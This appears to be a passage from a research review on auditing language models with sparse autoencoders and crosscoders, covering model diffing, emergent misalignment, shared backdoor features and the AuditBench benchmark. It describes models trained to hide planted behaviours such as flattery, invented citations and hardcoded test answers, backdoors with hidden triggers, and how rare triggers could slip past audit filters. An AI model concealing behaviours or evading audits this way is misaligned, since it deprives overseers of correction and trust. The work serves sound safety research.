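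Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design against known answers by generating activations from 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. They passed model B's concepts through a random linear map to imitate a different architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the new design's dedicated features. The new design usually had a higher rate of false alarms, meaning shared concepts in an exclusive set or features that matched no concept.

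In real models, no one knows beforehand which features are exclusive, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model along its own version of the direction, using prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the dedicated features received the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

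A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature with this score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen may well represent floating islands in a way that the linear map did not capture. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

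The features they highlight had clear effects on behaviour:

| Model | Compared with | Feature | Effect of strengthening or suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda when strengthened, franker answers about Tiananmen Square when suppressed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority when strengthened |
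| GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3 8B version) | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses a sandwich recipe when strengthened, attempts protected text when suppressed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3 8B version) | ChatGPT identity | Calls itself ChatGPT when strengthened |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3 8B version) | GPT-OSS 20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda when strengthened, less censorship when suppressed |

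The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. The researchers looked for political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. When they suppressed it, the model usually invented the text of protected works instead of reciting it.

Whether a feature is exclusive to one model depends on which other model the auditor compares it with. The party-alignment feature, for example, appeared in both Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek model whose name indicates that it was built on Qwen3 8B, so the second finding is not independent of the first. If an auditor compared these two models, the feature would probably count as shared, and a search for differences would miss it.

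### The argument for accepting false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features in the exclusive sets do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They argue that this is acceptable in an audit because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, and later tests can remove the false alarms. They propose using the crosscoder as a first screen, followed by experiments on the features it flags.

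The argument is sound as long as the later tests are practical. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 546 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, to review the 6,554 features reserved for one model. The full dictionary of 131,072 would take 20 times as long. Jiralerspong and Bricken shorten the list further by having a language model label each feature and flag any label that suggests harm, such as deception, censorship or violence.

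An auditor may accept false alarms from the crosscoder to avoid missing a harmful feature, but then filtering the flagged features by label can reintroduce that risk. For example, a feature that responds to a trigger phrase might get a harmless-sounding label like "unusual string of characters", and the auditor might discard it.

Training the crosscoder several times can also reduce the number of features an auditor misses. In five training runs that varied the seed or the number of reserved features, the broad party-alignment feature appeared every time, American exceptionalism appeared four times, and the narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending appeared two or three times each. These runs retrained only the crosscoder and left both language models unchanged. An auditor who kept only the features found in all five runs would have discarded all of these except party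 alignment. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a feature, at least one of three independent runs will find it 87.5% of the time.

The reserved sets also need their own control, because the design gives each model 6,554 places for exclusive features however similar the two models are. Training it on two copies of the same model would show how many readable "exclusive" features it produces when the models don't differ. This control is especially relevant to comparisons of a base model with its fine-tune, where preliminary experiments by Jiralerspong and Bricken found exclusive features that mirrored each other in the two models.

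### Misalignment that recurs in related models

Looking only for differences between models also assumes that harmful behaviour has a distinctive internal form in each one. Research on emergent misalignment gives reason to doubt this. In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on different harmful datasets. In each fine-tuned model, they found the direction separating misaligned answers from aligned ones. Most of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another, and removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others. If this held generally, an auditor could find the direction once and check every new model for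 it.

An August 2026 study found that it does not always hold, even among fine-tunes of one base. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on several datasets. The directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They then removed directions from the medical fine-tune and counted how often it gave misaligned but coherent answers:

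| Direction removed from the medical fine-tune | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code fine-tune | 15.28% |

Removing a direction taken from another fine-tuned model more than tripled this model's rate of misalignment. The comparison did not include a random direction as a control, so removing any direction might have caused part of the increase. An auditor who relied on the other model's direction would still have made this model more harmful.

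Li, Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the format of the training data. Soligo and colleagues found high similarities using datasets in which a user asks for advice. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the medical data as code with the same content, the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions in Qwen was only 0.46. They also found that prompts closer to the fine-tuning data, as measured in the base model's activations, tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

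In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) asked whether the agreement extends to attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of each of 368 heads into the base model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the base model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Random top fives would have fewer than 0.001 heads in common on average.

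Misaligned answers fell sharply when Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the same heads in the base model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had little effect on average.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
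| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Putting one fine-tune's heads into another restored 59% to 119% of their effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers. But the tests used only nine prompts, and the example answers that defined the misalignment directions all came from the medical fine-tune, which may have biased the results towards agreement. All three datasets also consisted of advice, the format for which Li, Dai and colleagues found the greatest similarity.

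A shared base model could explain this agreement simply. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5 14B read identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The difference in activations defined a small subspace, and the subspaces from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random ones would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the subspace from its activations, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Separately trained fine-tunes of this model shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

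The fine-tunes therefore seem to have used something they inherited, so their agreement does not show that a model trained from scratch would have the same direction. The direction may still help an auditor, because many models in use are fine-tunes of a few popular bases. Nadaf's results come from a single base model, and removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

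For models with different bases, the evidence is much weaker. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same insecure code. Syed measured misalignment narrowly, by counting how many of 115 answers to non-coding questions contained code or references to insecure programming. Removing a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, and removing random directions reduced it much less in three of the four models. Syed then used linear maps to translate directions between models. Six of the 12 translated directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or unrelated directions did about as well, so these reductions are not evidence that the models share a misalignment feature.

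In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. An auditor who finds a familiar misalignment direction would still have to test which harmful behaviours the model shows.

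### Features shared by different backdoors

Planted behaviours may also have parts in common. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted backdoors in Qwen3 8B that differed in both trigger and effect. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it behind a password, and a third made it produce a fixed threatening phrase. For each backdoor *b*, they ran the clean and altered models on the same triggered prompts and calculated the average change in every SAE feature:

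$$\Delta_i^{(b)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered prompts}}\left[z_{i}^{\text{backdoored}}-z_{i}^{\text{clean}}\right].$$

The researchers listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors and kept any feature that appeared on at least two lists. Five features out of about 65,000 qualified. They then suppressed each of the five in models with four other backdoors, which they had not used to select the features.

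| Backdoor not used for selection | Fall in success rate, least effective feature | Fall in success rate, most effective feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 8% | 81% |
| Wrong judgements of sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong judgements of sentiment, planted by editing weights | 3% | 42% |

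Each backdoor responded substantially to at least one of the five features, but no feature worked well on all of them. The backdoor that the researchers planted by editing weights directly was the hardest to suppress. They conclude that the shared structure is not universal and that some backdoors use other mechanisms.

Mahmoud and colleagues selected only features that recurred across backdoors, because features found with just one might be accidents of its trigger or training data. This filter helped, since the selected features could suppress backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. But it counted recurrence across backdoors in one base model, not across separately trained networks. The study covers six models from three families, each with its own SAE, so it shows that the method works in several families but does not match individual features between them.

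The SAEs may also have biased the results toward shared features. They were public dictionaries made before the backdoors existed, so they would have no separate entry for a new direction created by a backdoor. The method can detect existing features that a backdoor reuses, but it could easily miss new ones. Repeating the procedure with a harmless fine-tune would show whether any of the five features change after almost any further training.

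Detection was less successful than suppression. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and tested whether it could recognise triggered prompts for the others. Across the six models, it scored between 0.60 and 0.81, where chance is 0.5. An auditor using it on a suspect model would also need to include the trigger in the test prompts, since the features change only when the trigger appears.

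### Rare triggers and recurrence filters

A backdoor has to detect its trigger and produce the harmful behaviour. The evidence for shared structure mostly concerns the behaviour. The part that detects the trigger could be as unusual as the trigger itself, so a filter that keeps only features recurring across models could discard it.

This is only an inference, because nobody in either line of work has shown that trigger features are unstable. It rests on two observations: unstable dictionary features often respond to odd strings, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a trigger can be a rare token. The inference does not apply to triggers that are ordinary phrases, writing styles or facts about the context. Even when the trigger is a rare string, fine-tuning might make the response to it stronger and easier for an SAE to find.

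Researchers could test the inference by planting one harmful behaviour in copies of a base model, using a rare string as the trigger in some copies and a common phrase or a topic in others. They would train further copies to give a harmless response to the same triggers. For each copy, they would train perhaps 20 SAEs, each with a different seed and data order. They would count a feature as a trigger feature if it responded to the trigger but not to near-misses, such as the same string with one character changed, and if removing it weakened the planted behaviour.

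They could then calculate how often each trigger feature reappeared in the other dictionaries and apply the filter, for instance by keeping only features found in at least 95% of them. A fair comparison would use ordinary features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly. If trigger features for rare strings failed the filter more often than these, something other than rarity would be causing the failures. If both groups failed equally often, rarity would explain the failures, but the filter would still hide the trigger from the auditor.

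The text used to train the SAEs would also have to vary. An outside auditor doesn't know the trigger, so the realistic case is text that never contains it. Other runs could include it once per million tokens or once per 10,000. The researchers should record separately how often the SAE failed to find a trigger feature and how often the filter removed one the SAE had found, because adding the trigger to the text might solve only the first problem.

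If an attacker poisons one model, clean networks trained from other seeds are unlikely to connect the trigger string with the harmful behaviour, so a filter that requires a match in those networks will tend to discard that connection by design. It is an open question whether several networks trained on the same poisoned data would all develop matching trigger features, and testing this requires a separate retraining experiment. If they do, a developer who retrains on that data would see the backdoor recur and could mistake it for a normal part of the model.

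## Dividing audit effort between recurring and model-specific features

Since neither recurring nor model-specific features alone make a safe shortlist, an auditor needs a way to divide time between them. One way is to give each feature a priority:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{h\,r}{c}$$

A feature's audit priority is *hr*/*c*, where *h* is the probability that the feature is relevant to harmful behaviour, *r* is the probability that examining such a feature yields a correct finding, and *c* is the time the examination takes. Suppose one feature has a 1% chance of being relevant to harm, and examining it takes five minutes with an 80% chance of success. Another has a 4% chance of being relevant, but examining it takes ten minutes with a 40% chance of success. Both have a priority of 0.0016 per minute.

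Recurrence is mainly evidence about *r*. Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels for stable dictionary features predicted activity better than labels for unstable ones, and that stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect label scores. Stable features outnumber unstable ones about five to one in that dictionary, so the 4.5-fold difference means little unless equal numbers of each were scored. A correct finding also requires more than a good label, because matched features can respond to the same inputs and still have different effects.

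Recurrence is much less informative about *h*. The ablation studies measured how features affect the prediction of ordinary text, and a feature can have a large effect on prediction without being related to harm. *h* may be higher among features with no match when the concern is a backdoor planted in one model, and higher among recurring features when it is a tendency that many chat models share, such as flattery. The effect on *c* is mixed, because an auditor can reuse notes on a recurring feature but must first spend effort finding out which features recur.

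### A break-even example

A hypothetical dictionary has 12,000 recurring and 4,000 non-recurring features, and 20 of the 16,000 are relevant to a hidden behaviour. Examining a relevant feature succeeds 80% of the time if it recurs and 40% of the time if it doesn't. All examinations take the same effort, and the auditor picks features at random within each group.

Let *s* be the share of relevant features that recur. Each recurring feature examined yields an average of $20s \times 0.8/12{,}000$ findings, and each non-recurring feature yields $20(1-s)\times 0.4/4{,}000$. These are equal when

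$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{0.4}{0.8}\times\frac{12{,}000}{4{,}000}=1.5,$$

which gives *s* = 0.6. Starting with recurring features therefore finds more only if over 60% of the relevant features recur. The number of relevant features cancels out, and the break-even point is the same for any budget too small to cover the whole dictionary.

| Share of relevant features that recur | Findings per 1,000 recurring features | Findings per 1,000 non-recurring features |
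|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If relevant features were spread evenly through the dictionary, 75% of them would recur, and the auditor should start with the recurring group. Because examinations of non-recurring features succeed half as often, the auditor should examine those first only if they are more than twice as likely to be relevant.

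The break-even share depends heavily on that success rate. It would fall to 43% if examining non-recurring features succeeded only 20% of the time, and rise to 75% at an 80% success rate. Better methods for studying non-recurring features would therefore weaken the case for starting with recurring ones.

No one seems to have published a measurement of *s* for a real hidden behaviour, and this uncertainty is a reason to divide the budget. Suppose the auditor thinks *s* is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and can examine 2,000 features, or about 167 hours of work at five minutes each.

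| Features examined | Average number of findings | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 recurring | 1.3 | 59% |
| 2,000 non-recurring | 2.0 | 67% |
| 1,000 of each | 1.7 | 82% |

Examining only non-recurring features gives the highest average, but the auditor will probably find nothing if *s* is 90%. An even split is the better choice here because one finding may be enough to start a productive investigation.

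### A procedure for ordering the work

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure separately, but apparently not the whole sequence in an audit.

1. Train at least five dictionaries on the same layer, with different seeds and data orders, and record how often each feature recurs. Researchers have tested this step thoroughly, though mostly with the data in a fixed order. An auditor who has only one dictionary can estimate recurrence with the method of Lim and colleagues. When they fitted it on Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-410M, it ranked a recurring feature above a non-recurring one 82% of the time, compared with 83% when fitted on the larger model. But a version fitted on dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens managed only 70% on dictionaries trained on a billion.

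2. Rank features by causal importance after correcting for the dominant direction, as Delisle and Tan did. They tested the correction on several language models, but not in a search for hidden behaviour.

3. Group the unmatched features by subspace and examine each group as a unit. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that these subspaces recur. A simple classifier trained on one dictionary's decoder directions also picked out unstable features in another dictionary about as well as in its own. On artificial data, they partly recovered the true features by clustering examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active. Using such groups in an audit of a real model is still a proposal.

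4. Compare the model with an earlier version or a rival, and add the features that differ to the shortlist whether or not they recur. Model diffing of this kind has found planted behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI used it to study emergent misalignment. The first step was to select the SAE features whose activations differed most before and after a problematic fine-tuning.

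5. Ablate the shortlisted features, then repeat each important ablation on the feature's match in a second dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested the repetition on vision encoders only, so its use on language models is a proposal.

6. Reserve part of the budget for unmatched features that the other steps have not selected, and choose among them at random. This is a proposal, and no experiment supports a particular share. Random choice has the advantage that it lets the auditor estimate what the other steps missed. If 1,000 features drawn from 4,000 yield one finding, and examination succeeds 40% of the time, the best estimate is that the group contains about ten relevant features. With a single finding, that estimate is very rough.

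### Costs and access

*Group-SAE* (2024) splits the compute for training dictionaries between running the model once to generate activations (*A*) and training each SAE on them (*T*). The paper uses this split for dictionaries from different layers, but it also applies to dictionaries trained from different seeds. If the auditor stores the activations, the total compute for *n* dictionaries is *A* + *nT*.

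For a large model, *A* is much bigger than *T*. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes two operations per parameter per token, and training it takes six. Running a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about $1.4\times10^{20}$ operations. Training a dictionary of 65,536 features on the resulting activations, which have a width of 8,192, takes about $6.4\times10^{18}$. In total, five dictionaries would take only about 18% more operations than one.

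Training dictionaries on small models takes little compute in absolute terms. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that training a dictionary of 24,576 features on a billion tokens from GPT-2 Small took 20 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, the 96 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues would have taken about 80 days on a single GPU, and five would take about four days.

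Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computation. A billion activation vectors of width 8,192, at two bytes per number, take up 16.4 terabytes. *Llama Scope* (2024) avoids storage by generating activations during training, which made it possible to train SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100. But separate training runs may have to regenerate the same activations.

Another option is to store fewer activations and train on each several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that this cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in its experiments, which would reduce 16.4 terabytes to between 0.26 and 2 terabytes. The study used explained variance to set its limits on reuse, but Ghosh and colleagues found that explained variance does not guarantee reproducible features, so an auditor who reuses data should check recurrence separately.

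If the 70-billion-parameter model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, retraining it would take about 30,000 times as much computation as collecting its activations on a billion tokens. Few developers would do this for an audit, so an auditor of a frontier model will mostly have evidence of recurrence across dictionaries, not across networks.

What an outside evaluator can do depends on access:

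| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Chat or text completion | Tests of behaviour, but none of the six steps |
| Stored activations | Retraining dictionaries, removing the dominant direction, grouping unmatched features |
| Stored activations from two models on the same text | Model diffing as well |
| Weights | Ablation as well |
| Training data, code and enough computing power | Retraining the network |

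Anyone can download the weights of an open model and carry out most of the procedure. Retraining also requires the original data and code, which few developers release, though OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, has a fully public training process. For a closed model, evaluators depend on the developer. A developer unwilling to share weights could still supply activations. Evaluators could use these to measure recurrence across dictionaries, but not to test what any feature does.

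### What AuditBench found

*AuditBench*, first published in February 2026, can measure whether an auditing tool helps an investigator. Its researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russian geopolitical interests or hardcoding answers to programming tests. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents about the model. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using either only answers that concealed it or a method called KTO, which also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. These combinations give 56 models.

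The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any was correct. The researchers compared 13 configurations, running each 16 times on every model.

The most successful tools used a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time. These could be raw text for the target model to continue, conversations for which it had to write the next user message, or prompts that included the first words of its answer.

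| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Supplied answer openings with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

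The five tools that use the model's internals were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which turns intermediate activations into word predictions) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations). These tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but did slightly worse than chat alone on KTO-trained models. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

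SAEs did help with one document-trained model, which opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool, which listed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the tools with generated inputs.

The researchers found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's results, and they give three reasons. First, agents don't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Second, a tool can distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Third, agents may fail to form the right hypothesis. For the model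 that hardcoded answers to programming tests, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers.

The probability *r* in the priority formula therefore depends on both the feature and the investigator. Ranking by recurrence might remove some distracting entries from the list, but it would not help an agent that sees the right feature and draws no conclusion from it.

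### Testing recurrence on a benchmark

No published study appears to have tested a recurrence ranking on AuditBench. The benchmark's own SAE tool selects features by activation strength. Later work has mostly used models' self-reports instead. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights that makes fine-tuned models describe their own learned behaviours. They report 59% success, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses internals. These figures may not be comparable with those in the table, because the AuditBench researchers found an error in the KTO training data and retrained the affected models. *WaXup* (2026) evaluates another self-report method on the benchmark's Qwen models.

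A fair test would keep the SAE tool, its filters and the number of features shown, and change only the order. Researchers could compare ranking by activation strength with ranking the most recurrent features first, the least recurrent first, an even mixture and a random order. They would need new dictionaries, because the tool uses a single public dictionary made for the original Llama model. Measuring recurrence only on that model would also give every target the same ranking, whatever its hidden behaviour. Five dictionaries for each of the 56 targets would mean training 280. A pilot could use the 12 models that AuditBench set aside for developing tools and train only 60.

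Since the hidden behaviours are known, researchers could also measure *s* directly. They would count a feature as relevant if suppressing it weakened the behaviour, then calculate the share of relevant features that recur. This would show which side of the break-even point each behaviour falls on, even if the agent made poor use of the features.

The test would give a clear answer only if the effect were large. Each ranking would get 896 runs. With success rates near 35%, the standard error of the difference between two rankings would be about 2.3 percentage points if all runs were independent, but runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing the rankings behaviour by behaviour would be safer, but there are only 14 behaviours.

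How researchers plant a behaviour can also affect the result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied greatly. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's ordinary training or passed them on by training it on another model's outputs. The researchers got so little valid signal from SAEs that they left SAEs out of the main results. Ranking the features in an SAE's dictionary cannot help auditors find a behaviour if the dictionary has no feature for it.

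Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which can distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from the same suite and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They recommend checking a test model's general abilities and the naturalness of its outputs as well as the planted behaviour. Even with these checks, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out.

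All the AuditBench models in the main experiments are fine-tunes of one Llama model, so researchers can use them to test whether features recur across dictionaries, but not across independently trained networks. The suite from Szablewski and colleagues includes a family of models that hold false beliefs about baking cakes, trained with three different data orders. Researchers could check whether the features behind those beliefs recur when the fine-tuning is repeated. This would be only a partial test of recurrence across independently trained networks, because all three versions start from the same base weights.
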